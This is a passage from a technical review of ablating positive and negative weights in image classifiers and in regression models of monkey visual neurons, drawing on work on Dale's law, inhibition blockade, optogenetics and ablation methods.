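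Chance also affects which image a search produces. Xiao and Kreiman found that searches from different random starts reached similar activations, with a standard deviation below 10%, but produced visibly different images. In AlexNet's later layers, an image halfway between two successful ones activated the unit less than either did, so the successful images weren't slight variations on a single best image. The similarity between an intact image and an ablated one therefore needs comparing with the similarity between two intact images of the same unit. Making 20 images per condition allows this comparison.

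Preferred images can even be faked. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrained networks so that the search would end at a picture of their choice. In the region of artificial images that a search normally passes through, they made the unit's response follow

f(q) = C − (γ/2) ‖q* − q‖²

where q is the current image, q* is the chosen one, and C and γ are constants. Every uphill step then leads to q*. A second part of the training objective kept the network's activity on real photographs close to what it had been.

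In one test, researchers made the preferred image of ResNet-50's wolf spider unit resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The new images had the dog's eyes and fur pattern and the green of the ball. The network's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to about 74.8%, and the unit separated photographs of wolf spiders from other photographs as well as it had before.

Nobody tampered with the classifiers in the ablation study, and the attack was designed for searches that follow gradients from a known starting region. A gradient-free search through a generator visits different images. The experiment still matters because it shows that a unit's preferred image can be almost unrelated to its behavior on photographs, so an ablation could change one without changing the other.

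Even a faithful image is easy to misread. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, an article in Distill, describes units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. The photographs that activate them often show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, so someone might well label such a unit an object detector, although it responds to a difference in frequency. In these photographs the object is high-frequency and the background is low-frequency, the reverse of the pairing that Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found for class units. In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang makes a related point that calling a neuron that responds to cats a "cat neuron" can be useful but can also mislead.

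Researchers disagree about how much image classifiers depend on texture, so the term needs careful use. According to an influential line of work, classifiers rely more on local texture than on overall shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this, using tests that suppress one kind of visual cue at a time. Either way, fur is a texture that helps to identify a dog, so a dog unit should have positive weights for it. The finding about negative weights is therefore better read as a claim about backgrounds than about texture in general.

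Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce anticipated several of these problems. They used two generators with opposite biases, a group of classifiers, and LPIPS and frequency analysis alongside the detector. These checks make it unlikely that the main contrast comes from a quirk of one tool, but all the tools could still share a bias toward objects. They also accept that the boundaries between shape and texture, and between foreground and background, remain unresolved. Experiments with photographs would help, and they require no generator, detector or search. An experimenter could paste a dog onto many backgrounds, or swap the dog and keep the background, and record how much negative contribution the dog unit receives each time. If negative weights mainly carry context, changing the background should affect that contribution more than swapping the dog.

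### The Dale index and accuracy

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also found that the Dale index (D) of each channel's outgoing weights was close to 0.5 in untrained networks and rose during training. The index was higher in deeper layers, and higher in VGG networks with batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's activity during training. Networks with a higher average index in the output layer were more accurate on ImageNet.

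Random signs don't give an index of exactly 0.5, because the larger of two shares is always at least half. For n independent random signs,

D ≈ 0.5 + 0.4/√n

With 1,000 classes this is 0.513, so any appreciable rise above that level needs an explanation.

The correlation with accuracy is weak evidence that sign consistency helps a network to classify, partly because there are few standard architectures to compare. With five networks, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with ten it has to exceed 0.63. These thresholds also assume that the networks are independent, but versions of VGG with slightly different depths share most of their design. Architecture families also differ in depth, training methods and the size of the last hidden layer, any of which could affect both accuracy and the index. Batch normalization is probably one such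 factor, since it often improves accuracy too.

A stronger test would be to train one architecture many times and check whether the runs with a higher index are more accurate. An even better test would be to change the index and measure accuracy. In the output layer, the softmax allows a shift that raises the index to 1 without changing any prediction, so the index itself can't make a network accurate. At most, a higher index is a sign of something else that improves accuracy, such as more selective features.

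The harm to learning that Cornford and colleagues attribute to Dale's principle points the same way. *Learning Better with Dale’s Law* reports it for recurrent networks too, when engineers simply divide the units into excitatory and inhibitory groups. Both papers describe designs that avoid the damage, so the constraint is compatible with good performance. That is a long way from causing it. (A network that becomes more consistent as it learns could of course differ from one that has no choice.)

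The growth of the index during training has at least one rival explanation. *Bug or Feature²*, by Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, proves that activation functions with mostly positive outputs, combined with standard losses, push the weights that follow them in a negative direction early in training. This drift would make outgoing signs more consistent whatever the channels represent. It can't move the class average in a softmax output layer under plain gradient descent, but it could contribute to the rise in hidden layers. If drift is responsible, most of the consistent channels should be negative, which is easy to check.

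This is in some tension with *Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026), which found that most weights keep their initial sign throughout training and that the pattern of signs in a trained layer has the same spectrum as a table of coin flips. If only 10% of a channel's weights changed sign, its index could rise from 0.51 to no more than about 0.61. Even that much consistency should be visible in the spectrum. AlexNet's output layer connects 4,096 hidden units to 1,000 classes. If the average index there were 0.6, the largest singular value of the sign table, which measures its strongest single pattern, would be at least 400, compared with about 96 for coin flips. So either the average index in ordinary layers stays very close to 0.5, or the output layer is an exception to Sakai and Ichikawa's finding. Publishing the sign table's spectrum alongside its Dale index would settle this.

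Strong sign consistency can arise without a softmax. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) describes a network fitted to the responses of many neurons, each of which reads out the same 16 features with its own weights. For 11 of the features, more than 90% of the nonzero weights had the same sign, so few neurons were driven by the negative of a feature that drove many others. The model has no softmax across classes, so a feature's weights can't all be shifted together without changing the output. This makes its sign consistency harder to dismiss than a high index in a classifier's output layer.

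### Pruning each sign separately

Besides ablating a unit's input weights of one sign to see what it loses, researchers can use pruning to see how many connections of each sign a network needs. Andrade and colleagues adapted an existing pruning method to prune positive and negative connections separately. The original method uses forward activity and backward gradients to score each connection by its importance to a category, then deletes the lowest-scoring connections.

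Suppose a unit has four positive connections with importance scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, and four negative ones with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Keeping the highest-scoring half overall would keep only the positive connections, so the unit would have no negative connections left to suppress its response. Keeping the highest-scoring half of each sign would keep the positive connections scored 8 and 7 and the negative ones scored 4 and 3.

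Andrade and colleagues also added a rule for deciding how much to prune from each layer. With both changes, the circuits were sparser, more accurate and more consistent than those from earlier methods. The circuits were only 6% of the size of AlexNet, mostly because they kept few weights in the three fully connected layers, which contain about 96% of the network's weights. They kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth.

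Different categories used mostly different connections in the later layers. The median connection in layer 6 appeared in only 3 of the 1,000 circuits. If each circuit had kept a random 5.2% of the layer, a typical connection would have appeared in about 52. The average must be at least that high, so a minority of connections must appear in a great many circuits. Many late-layer connections served almost exclusively animate or almost exclusively inanimate categories.

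The results fit the view that a class needs a small, specific set of negative connections as well as positive ones, which would be surprising if negative weights carried only general information about the background. But the method balances the signs by design, so the balance in the finished circuits isn't a finding. The method also makes two changes to earlier methods at once, so its improvement over them can't be attributed to either change alone. In addition, a circuit for one category can become more accurate on that category by producing more false positives, as a dog unit does when it loses its negative weights. A direct test would prune positive and negative weights from these circuits separately, by the same amount, and count both the missed dogs and the cats labeled as dogs.

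## Ablating fitted models of visual neurons

No one can measure the input weights of a neuron in a monkey's brain or delete the negative ones. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce therefore extended their work from classifiers to the brain by fitting models to neurons' responses and ablating the models. A classifier's weights produce its output, but a neuron model's weights are only estimates, and the model can predict the neuron's responses well even if those weights have little to do with the neuron's real inputs.

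### How to build a neuron model

Researchers show an animal a set of images and record the neuron's firing rate for each one. They run the same images through a trained classifier and note the activity of every unit in one layer. A regression then looks for weights that turn those activities into the firing rate:

r̂ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

Here r̂ is the predicted rate, xᵢ is the activity of unit i, and β₀ is a constant. This is the same sum as a unit's pre-activation, so sign-specific ablation works the same way. If the activities come from a rectifier, the bounds on ablated responses hold too.

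Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce used the 4,096 units that feed AlexNet's class units, and 160 images. With more features than images, an ordinary regression has infinitely many perfect solutions. They therefore used partial least squares, which first combines the features into a few summary variables that vary strongly with the firing rate, then predicts the rate from those. In the first summary variable, the weight of feature i is proportional to its covariance with the firing rate:

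wᵢ ∝ Σₘ (xᵢₘ − x̄ᵢ)(rₘ − r̄)

where m runs over the images. Later summary variables correct what the earlier ones got wrong.

### What the monkey experiments found

The recordings came from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, from V4, a mid-level area, and from IT, a late area where many neurons respond to objects. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also searched for the images that the living neurons preferred, using firing rate in place of a unit's response. The fitted models preferred features similar to those the neurons preferred. This comparison is a useful check because a model could fit the responses to 160 images and still prefer quite different features.

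In the models, deleting positive weights changed the preferred image more than deleting negative weights did. It also lowered the predicted firing rates, whereas deleting negative weights had little effect on them. The same was true of the rates measured in the monkeys, where images made with the positive weights removed suppressed the recorded neurons' responses. These results held for single neurons and for populations, across 59 models.

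The bounds guarantee that predicted rates can't rise when positive weights are removed. The measured drop is nearly as predictable, because a search that uses a model without positive weights does not favor features that excite the neuron. The real neuron should therefore respond weakly to the result, as it does to most images. A firing rate below the blank-screen rate would be more interesting, since it would require actual suppression.

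Each AlexNet unit feeds many neuron models, so it has a Dale index here too. The units with the most consistently positive weights had localized features, while those with the most consistently negative weights had larger, more dispersed ones, similar to the division in the classifiers. This result is less convincing for V1 than for IT, because V1 neurons respond to small edges in particular places and a late layer of a classifier keeps little of that information.

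The most valuable experiment didn't depend on the fitted weights. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce cleared the background around each neuron's preferred feature, and the neuron responded more strongly. They think clearing the background probably reduced inhibition, which would fit the idea that inhibitory inputs carry context. But a feature also stands out more on a plain background, and the clutter may have weakened the signal in an earlier visual area.

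### Negative weights without inhibition

A fitted negative weight can appear even if nothing inhibits the neuron. Let s be the strength of a snout in an image and d the amount of clutter. One AlexNet unit responds to both, with activity s + d, and another responds only to d. The neuron simply follows s. The best prediction is then

r̂ = 1·(s + d) − 1·d = s

The second unit gets a weight of −1, although clutter never inhibits the neuron. The regression uses it to subtract the clutter from the first unit's activity. (Statisticians call such a predictor a suppressor variable, which is unfortunate in this context.)

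| Snout s | Clutter d | Neuron | Intact model | Model without its negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

After the ablation, the model responds to clutter and its average prediction doubles, just as one would expect from a neuron that has lost its inhibition. If s and d are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between prediction and neuron falls from 1 to

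Var(s) / √(Var(s) · Var(s + d)) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

Now suppose that clutter does inhibit another neuron, so that its rate above baseline is s − d, and that one AlexNet unit responds only to s and the other only to d. The best weights are again +1 and −1, and deleting the negative one again lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.71, so the ablation doesn't distinguish the two neurons.

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found that predictions from the positive weights alone were less accurate on both the training and the test images, and concluded that the models need inputs of both signs. That is probably true of the models, but the neuron that follows s shows that it needn't be true of the neurons they were fitted to.

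The raw covariances are more helpful, because clutter has no correlation with the neuron that follows s but a correlation of −0.71 with the neuron that it inhibits. This also means that the result can depend on the number of summary variables used in partial least squares. For the neuron that follows s, one summary variable gives the clutter unit a weight of zero, and two give it the full −1. The ablations are therefore worth repeating with different numbers of summary variables.

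Changing the image is an even better test. If a neuron follows s, removing the clutter shouldn't change its firing, so the increase in firing after the background was cleared counts against the idea that the negative weights only cancel clutter. This increase is the best evidence in the monkey experiments that context suppresses these neurons, through whatever mechanism.

### Many features and few images

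The problem gets worse when there are far more features than images. Once the averages are subtracted, 160 images can constrain the weights in at most 159 independent directions. With 4,096 weights, that leaves at least 3,937 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the prediction for any of the 160 images. Many of those changes would flip the signs of some weights. Among weights that give the same predictions, the regression method selects one set by its own criterion, such as keeping the weights small, and not by the neuron's responses.

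Features that resemble each other add to the trouble. If two features have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their ordinary regression weights grows in proportion to

1/(1 − ρ²)

which is about ten at ρ = 0.95. For positively correlated features, the two errors also tend to go in opposite directions, because an overestimate of one weight can make up for an underestimate of the other. Two near-copies of the same snout detector can therefore end up with a positive and a negative weight. Partial least squares reduces this effect by using only a few summary variables, but then a feature's sign depends more on which other features it happens to vary with.

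Chance correlations can also affect the fitted weights. With 160 images, about 5% of unrelated features, or about 200 of AlexNet's 4,096 units, will have a correlation with the neuron stronger than 0.16 in either direction. A neuron unrelated to any of the units would therefore still get a model with positive and negative weights, in roughly equal numbers. Refitting the model on random halves of the images would show which signs are stable. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce acknowledge that a larger and more varied image set might improve their fits.

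Sparse models have less scope for cancellation, because each weight has fewer other features to cancel. In *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex*, most neurons use only one to four of the 16 available features, and for 63% of them a single feature carries more than half of the total squared weight. The weights in that model also have consistent signs across neurons, but this doesn't rule out cancellation, because if many neurons follow s, the clutter unit will get a negative weight in all of their models.

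### Deleting weights or refitting without them

An experimenter can delete the negative weights from a fitted model to test how much the model relied on them. Fitting a new model that may use only positive weights instead tests how well such a model can do with the same features.

The difference can be large. Suppose AlexNet has a third unit with activity s + e, where e is another nuisance, independent of d and with the same variance. The original model, (s + d) − d, gives this unit zero weight, and deleting the negative weight still gives a correlation of 0.71. A refitted positive-only model would average s + d and s + e, which partly cancels the nuisances and raises the correlation to 0.82. With ten such units, each with its own nuisance, the correlation would reach √(10/11), or about 0.95. In a large layer, a positive-only model may therefore do almost as well as an unrestricted one, even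 if the unrestricted model has many negative weights and predicts much worse when they are deleted.

SparseShape, the model in *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, used refitting. It describes the outlines of simple closed shapes by eight kinds of curve, four degrees of sharpness for convex and for concave parts, at nine positions. That gives 72 weights for each of 109 V4 neurons, fitted to about 220 of the 366 shapes the monkeys had seen. The fit minimizes

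½ Σₘ (rₘ − r̂ₘ)² + λ₁ Σᵢ |βᵢ| + λ₂ Σᵢ βᵢ²

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of two penalties. The first pushes many weights to exactly zero and the second keeps the rest small. This is the model whose median correlation on the test shapes fell from 0.60 to 0.52 when it could use only excitatory parts.

Some loss on the training shapes is almost inevitable, since the restricted model has less freedom. The loss on the test shapes is evidence that negative weights capture something general about these neurons. This loss is more interesting than it would be in AlexNet, because a model with 72 features has fewer ways to compensate. The correlations are modest partly because each neuron has only one recorded response per shape, so the noise can't be estimated.

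But the parts of a closed outline are not independent. A shape with a sharp point at the top has to curve back somewhere else, so one part can act as the clutter unit for another. One neuron in the study responded fairly strongly to shapes with three convex parts in excitatory positions. It responded much more weakly when the same shapes were rotated by 45 degrees, which moved two convex parts into inhibitory positions. The rotation also moved parts out of the excitatory positions, so the weaker response could be due to a loss of excitation. The paper proposes stimuli in which experimenters can remove one part without changing the curvature of the others, which would test the negative weights much more directly.

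A good fit is also weak evidence of which units a model depends on. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle fitted two models to the average response of the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Both models used the same AlexNet layer, but one allowed weights of both signs, while the other allowed only positive weights and pushed most of them to zero. The two models predicted the responses to 1,000 new images about equally well.

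For each model, Prince and colleagues then removed from AlexNet the 1% of the layer's units with the largest weights, and measured how much accuracy fell for each ImageNet category. The two patterns of accuracy loss had a correlation of only 0.149. Removing the positive-only model's units reduced accuracy for some categories whose photographs often include faces, such as trombone and balance beam. For the other model, the categories that lost the most accuracy included container ship and pole. This makes the positive-only model look more plausible for a face region. However, the models also differed in how many units they used, so the sign restriction may not explain all of the difference, and the comparison covers only one brain region in one person.

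Another way to choose between models is to synthesize new images with each one and show them to the animal. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* reports this test for an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially robust version. The two predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well, but when the same monkey saw the synthetic images the next day, the robust network's images controlled the neurons' firing far more precisely. A robust network might therefore be a better basis for sign-specific ablation than AlexNet, especially as the division between the signs was clearer in robust classifiers.

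### Neurons with an activating and a suppressing feature

Better evidence that suppression matters comes from two studies that looked for the images a neuron responds to least. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) began with the skewness of each unit's responses, which is high when a unit responds weakly to most photographs and strongly to a few, as rectified units in classifiers typically do. Median skewness was 2.06 in a middle layer of ResNet-50 and 4.43 in a late layer, but only 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons. Data from other experiments gave 1.17 in V1 and 0.69 in IT, so skewness seems to rise with depth in the classifier and fall with depth in the brain.

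To test whether a neuron's weakest responses were meaningful, Gondur and colleagues trained a model of each neuron and used it to pick, from 500,000 photographs, the ten predicted to excite the neuron most and the ten predicted to suppress it most. They showed these to the monkeys in a later session. The typical response to a photograph chosen to excite the neuron was at the 98.5th percentile of responses to random photographs, and the typical response to one chosen to suppress it was at the 5.5th. The neurons also fired less during the suppressing photographs than during the blank gray screen that followed.

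A drop in firing below the blank-screen rate is hard to explain with positive weights alone. If all the weights are positive and the features are never negative, the predicted rate can't fall below the constant β₀. A positive-only model could still fit the data if β₀ were very low and the gray screen itself excited the neuron, but that seems strained. The drop does not prove that inhibitory synapses on the recorded neuron cause the suppression, because the neuron may receive steady excitation from elsewhere that the image reduces at an earlier stage.

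Gondur and colleagues also found that ResNet-50's activities predicted V4 responses better after the rectifier than before it, even though the rectifier discards information. They propose that a ResNet-50 unit and a V4 neuron may share an exciting feature but have different suppressing ones. The rectifier removes the unit's mismatched suppressing feature, and the regression can then combine one rectified unit with a positive weight and another with a negative weight to match the neuron's pair of features. Deleting the negative weights of such a model would remove the suppressing feature from each pair.

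Franke, Karantzas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, using models of neurons in monkey V1 and V4, and found the same pattern in mice. They screened more than a million photographs and also synthesized images to find the highest and lowest responses. Many neurons had one feature that raised their firing and another that lowered it, and the second was often a different kind of feature, not simply the opposite of the first. These neurons tended to fire steadily even without a stimulus, so their firing could be suppressed.

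The two studies cast doubt on the claim that negative weights carry context. Gondur and colleagues compared exciting and suppressing photographs on 34 visual properties, such as contrast, color and the size of curves. The two sets differed a lot for individual neurons but hardly at all when averaged across neurons, so a given feature was about as likely to suppress a V4 neuron as to excite one. Franke and colleagues found that what excites one neuron often resembles what suppresses another. If suppressing inputs mostly carried backgrounds, one would expect the two sets to differ consistently, for instance in spatial frequency. Neither study directly measured whether a feature belonged to an object or its surroundings, so a weaker version of the claim could still be true.

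How the suppression arises is unknown, as a reviewer points out in a review published with *Dual-feature selectivity*. Franke and colleagues suggest a form of normalization, in which the activity of selected neighboring neurons scales down a neuron's response. If so, deleting a negative weight from a weighted sum would poorly approximate removing the suppression.

### Blocking inhibition in the cortex

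Physiologists have been removing inhibition from real neurons since the 1970s, when Adam Sillito treated the visual cortex of cats with drugs that block GABA-A receptors. These receptors produce most of the cortex's fast inhibition. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond best to edges of one orientation. Under the drugs, many of them lost much of this selectivity, so inhibition seemed to create it.

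A later experiment blocked the receptors from inside a single neuron by filling the cell with a blocking solution during the recording. The neurons' spontaneous activity and their selectivity for the direction of movement changed, but all 18 neurons tested stayed selective for orientation, so excitation was apparently enough for orientation selectivity.

Blocking inhibition inside one cell is close to deleting one unit's negative weights. A drug that spreads through the tissue also blocks inhibition in the cell's neighbors. Many of those neighbors excite the cell, so its excitatory input changes too. This is more like deleting the negative weights of a whole layer whose units feed back into one another.

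*An emergent model of orientation selectivity in cat visual cortical simple cells* (Somers, Nelson and Sur, 1995) presents a circuit model that accounts for both results. Cells with similar preferences excite one another, which sharpens their tuning, and inhibition limits this excitation. A single cell that loses its inhibition can still receive well-tuned excitation from the others, but if the whole group loses inhibition, that excitation becomes less selective.

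The spike threshold provides a second explanation. Suppose a vertical edge gives a neuron 10 units of excitation and a horizontal edge gives it 6, while inhibition subtracts 6 from both. A common selectivity index divides the difference between the two responses by their sum.

| Inhibition left | Response to vertical | Response to horizontal | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 0 | 1 |
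| Half | 7 | 3 | 0.40 |
| None | 10 | 6 | 0.25 |

Removing the inhibition cuts the selectivity index by three quarters, even though the inhibition has no preference for either orientation. A loss of selectivity therefore doesn't show that the inhibition was itself selective. The neuron still prefers vertical edges after the ablation, so a test that only checks whether it is selective would miss the large drop. The size of the drop also depends on how much of the inhibition is removed.

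Busse, Carandini and colleagues (2011), in *GABA(A) Inhibition Controls Response Gain in Visual Cortex*, applied gabazine, a more selective blocker, to small areas of cat V1. Responses grew by as much as 300%, while selectivity for orientation and direction fell only slightly, often because responses to all orientations increased. A purely multiplicative increase, such as from 4 and 1 to 16 and 4, would leave the selectivity index unchanged. In this experiment, inhibition therefore mostly controlled how strongly the neurons responded and had little effect on their selectivity.

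In mice that produce less GABA from birth, Hagihara and Ohki (2013), in *Long-term down-regulation of GABA decreases orientation selectivity without affecting direction selectivity*, found that neurons responded more to orientations they didn't prefer, which weakened their orientation selectivity, while direction selectivity stayed the same. This is roughly the reverse of what the single-cell blockade did in cats. The species differ. A brain that develops with less GABA also has time to adjust its other connections, so comparing these mice with the cats is a bit like comparing a refitted model with one that has just lost its negative weights.

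Drugs are also unselective. Different types of inhibitory cell act on different parts of an excitatory neuron, and a GABA-A blocker affects all of them. In mouse V1, one common type most strongly inhibits neighbors that share its visual preferences. A regression is likely to miss this kind of inhibition. If a feature gives a neuron +5 directly and −3 through an inhibitory cell, its fitted weight will be +2, and deleting every negative weight from the model will not remove the inhibition. The sign of a fitted weight is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a feature inhibits the neuron.

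### Dale's law and predictions of optogenetic experiments

Optogenetics lets experimenters switch chosen types of neuron on or off with light, which makes it a much cleaner test of a fitted model than drugs are. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether models that obey Dale's law make better predictions. They built recurrent networks with one model neuron for each recorded neuron, and fitted the connections between the model neurons rather than a readout from AlexNet.

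Sourmpis and colleagues first built two artificial circuits, so that they would know the right answer. Each had two areas, A and B, with 250 spiking neurons per area. B sent signals back to A only in the second circuit, but the two circuits produced nearly identical activity when left alone. They fitted models to that activity, simulated the effect of light on area B, and compared the models' activity in area A with that of the true circuit. In the table, a smaller distance means a closer match to the true circuit.

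| Model | Circuit 1, no light | Circuit 1, light | Circuit 2, no light | Circuit 2, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Biologically informed network | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| The same, without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| The same, with long-range inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| The same, without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

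The ordinary network fitted the undisturbed activity slightly better than the biologically informed network did, but it was much worse at predicting the effect of the light. Each simulated trial could end in a burst of activity or in silence. The ordinary network's error in predicting how the light would change the share of bursts averaged 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the biologically informed network. Dale's law and a rule that inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area made the most difference, while spikes mattered much less. The ranking of the weaker models is uncertain because some estimates have wide margins of error (one estimate, 2.21, could be off by 1.6).

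Part of this advantage arises because the simulation silences an area by exciting its inhibitory neurons. Without Dale's law, the corresponding model neurons may excite some of their targets, so stimulating them may not silence the area. The artificial circuits also have separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which favors models that share this structure. But Sourmpis and colleagues found the same reversal in recordings from mice performing a task, where the circuit was not designed by anyone. The ordinary network did better on undisturbed trials and worse on trials with light.

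The monkey neuron models don't obey Dale's law. Researchers could fit a version in which each unit's weights onto the neurons it feeds are either all positive or all negative, then compare its predictions with what happens when light silences inhibitory cells in V4. The match between model and brain would still be loose, because AlexNet's units don't represent particular cells, but the comparison would test the negative weights against the effects of removing real inhibition.

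## Replacement values, interaction and compensation

Deleting an input weight has the same effect on a unit as fixing that input at zero, because the input contributes nothing in either case. Other units that share the input still receive its real value. Deleting a weight therefore amounts to choosing zero as the input's replacement value for that unit, and a different choice can change the result.

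### Where zero is

If an input comes from a rectifier, zero is a natural choice because it means that the feature is absent. For other inputs, zero can be arbitrary. Suppose an engineer subtracts 1 from the fourth input of the six-input unit, so that 1 becomes 0 and 0 becomes −1. The bias then has to drop from −0.1 to −0.7 to keep the unit's function the same. On the old scale, deleting the −0.6 weight left the response to stimulus A at 1.1. On the new scale, zero means that the input is fully on, so deleting the weight lowers the response to 0.5 and makes this inhibitory-like weight look excitatory.

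This can happen with neuron models fitted by partial least squares, which normally subtracts each feature's average before the fit. Deleting weights from the model in that form fixes each removed feature at its average, so the average prediction over the fitted images can't change, whichever sign is removed. If the experimenter first converts the model back to raw feature values that are never negative, removing positive weights lowers the average prediction and removing negative weights raises it, as usual.

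### Level and pattern

Any contribution splits into two parts. If mᵢ is the average value of input i, then

wᵢxᵢ = wᵢmᵢ + wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

Input i contributes wᵢxᵢ to a unit, where wᵢ is the weight and xᵢ is the input's activation. This contribution is the sum of wᵢmᵢ, where mᵢ is the input's mean activation across stimuli, and wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ). The first part is the same for every stimulus, so it acts like an addition to the bias and sets the unit's level. The second part varies between stimuli and gives the unit its pattern of response. Zeroing the weight removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the second.

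If each input to the unit in the worked example averages 0.5 over a large set of images, the positive weights contribute 0.75 on average and the negative weights contribute −0.5.

| Weights removed | Replacement for their inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive | Average | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | Zero | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Negative | Average | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

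The intact unit, with outputs of 1.1, 0.4 and 0, prefers A because of its negative weights, which subtract 1.0 from B and only 0.1 from A. Its positive weights slightly favor B, adding 1.5 to B and 1.3 to A. Under mean ablation, the unit still prefers A without its positive weights, but prefers B without its negative ones. Zeroing the positive weights removes so much drive that the rectifier sets every output to zero, so the preference for A wrongly seems to come from those weights.

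Replacing ablated inputs with their average instead of zero only adds a constant to a unit's response before the rectifier. The class units that Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce studied have no rectifier, so the same image gets the highest score with either replacement. The choice therefore doesn't affect their results on preferred images, but it does affect how much the response drops.

Mean ablation is less suitable for explaining a neuron's overall firing level, such as why it fires at 20 spikes per second instead of 5, because it preserves the inputs' average contribution. In cat visual cortex, inhibition seems to affect mostly this level.

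Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a related result about networks whose components add their outputs together. Deleting a component changes the output by the component's full value on the current input. Swapping in its value from another input changes the output by the difference between the two values. Neither effect limits the size of the other. On stimulus A, deleting the worked unit's positive weights changes the pre-activation by 1.3, and deleting the negative ones changes it by 0.1. Swapping in the inputs from stimulus B changes it by 0.2 for the positive weights and 0.9 for the negative ones. The positive weights therefore look 13 times as important as the negative ones under deletion, but the negative weights look 4.5 times as important as the positive ones under swapping.

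### Resampling and optimal constants

An input may never take its average value. If the three positive inputs are all on in half of the images and all off in the other half, each averages 0.5 but never equals 0.5. Resample ablation avoids this by using the values from another image, picked at random, and averaging the results over many draws. On stimulus B, the positive weights would then contribute either 1.5 or 0, and the output would be 0.4 or 0, for an average of 0.2, compared with 0 under mean ablation.

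Borrowed values bring a different problem, because they carry information about the wrong image. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make the network treat one input as another or can produce a contradictory mixture that it never met in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component with whichever constant does the least harm:

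a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x; a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact network's output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. Resampling can't give a lower average L than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and none of them does better.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a common task in this research. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone, and it has to supply "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. With those three methods, most of a typical component's apparent importance therefore came from spoofing.

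The worked unit gives a similar result. If we measure damage as the sum of the squared changes in its outputs for A, B and C, the constant that does the least damage is about 1.27 when replacing the total positive contribution and −0.6 when replacing the total negative one.

| Replacement | Damage without positive weights | Damage without negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.45 |
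| Optimal constant | 0.13 | 0.42 |

Positive and negative weights look about equally important when they are replaced with zeros or averages, but with optimal constants the negative weights matter more than three times as much. The positive contributions on these stimuli are fairly steady (1.3, 1.5 and 0.8), so a constant can approximate them well, while the negative contributions range from −0.1 to −1.0, too widely for any constant to do so.

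The constant used in optimal ablation is fitted to the stimuli, so it is safer to choose it on one set of images and measure the damage on another. Optimal ablation also does not count any loss that a constant can repair, so it is a poor way to study a unit's overall level.

### Activity that no real input produces

All of these replacements can put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activities of two units, plotted against each other for all real inputs, fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first unit's activity at the disc's right edge with the second unit's activity at its top edge gives a point √2 · r from the center, outside the disc. The same happens with almost any shape except a box aligned with the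 axes. Keeping a unit's negative inputs from one photograph and taking its positive inputs from another mixes values in the same way.

Grant and colleagues call a deviation from normal activations harmless if it doesn't affect later computations, and pernicious if it activates pathways that real inputs leave inactive. A pernicious deviation may even make the network behave as the experimenter's hypothesis predicts, but for a different reason.

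Ablating a class unit's input weights is fairly safe because its score is a weighted sum and only the softmax follows it. Ablation is riskier in a hidden layer, where deleting a unit's negative weights may push its output above any value the later layers received in training. A drop in the network's accuracy could then be due to how those layers process an unfamiliar input. Comparing the ablated unit's outputs with the intact unit's range on real photographs is an easy way to check for this.

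### When the effects don't add up

In the worked example, the unit's response to A exceeds its response to B by 0.7. Zeroing the positive weights reduces this difference by 0.7, to 0. Zeroing the negative weights reduces it by 0.9, to −0.2. The two reductions add up to 1.6, which is more than the original difference of 0.7.

The reason is that the effect of each group depends on whether the other is present, which is called an interaction. If v is the difference in response with a given set of weights in place, the size of the interaction is

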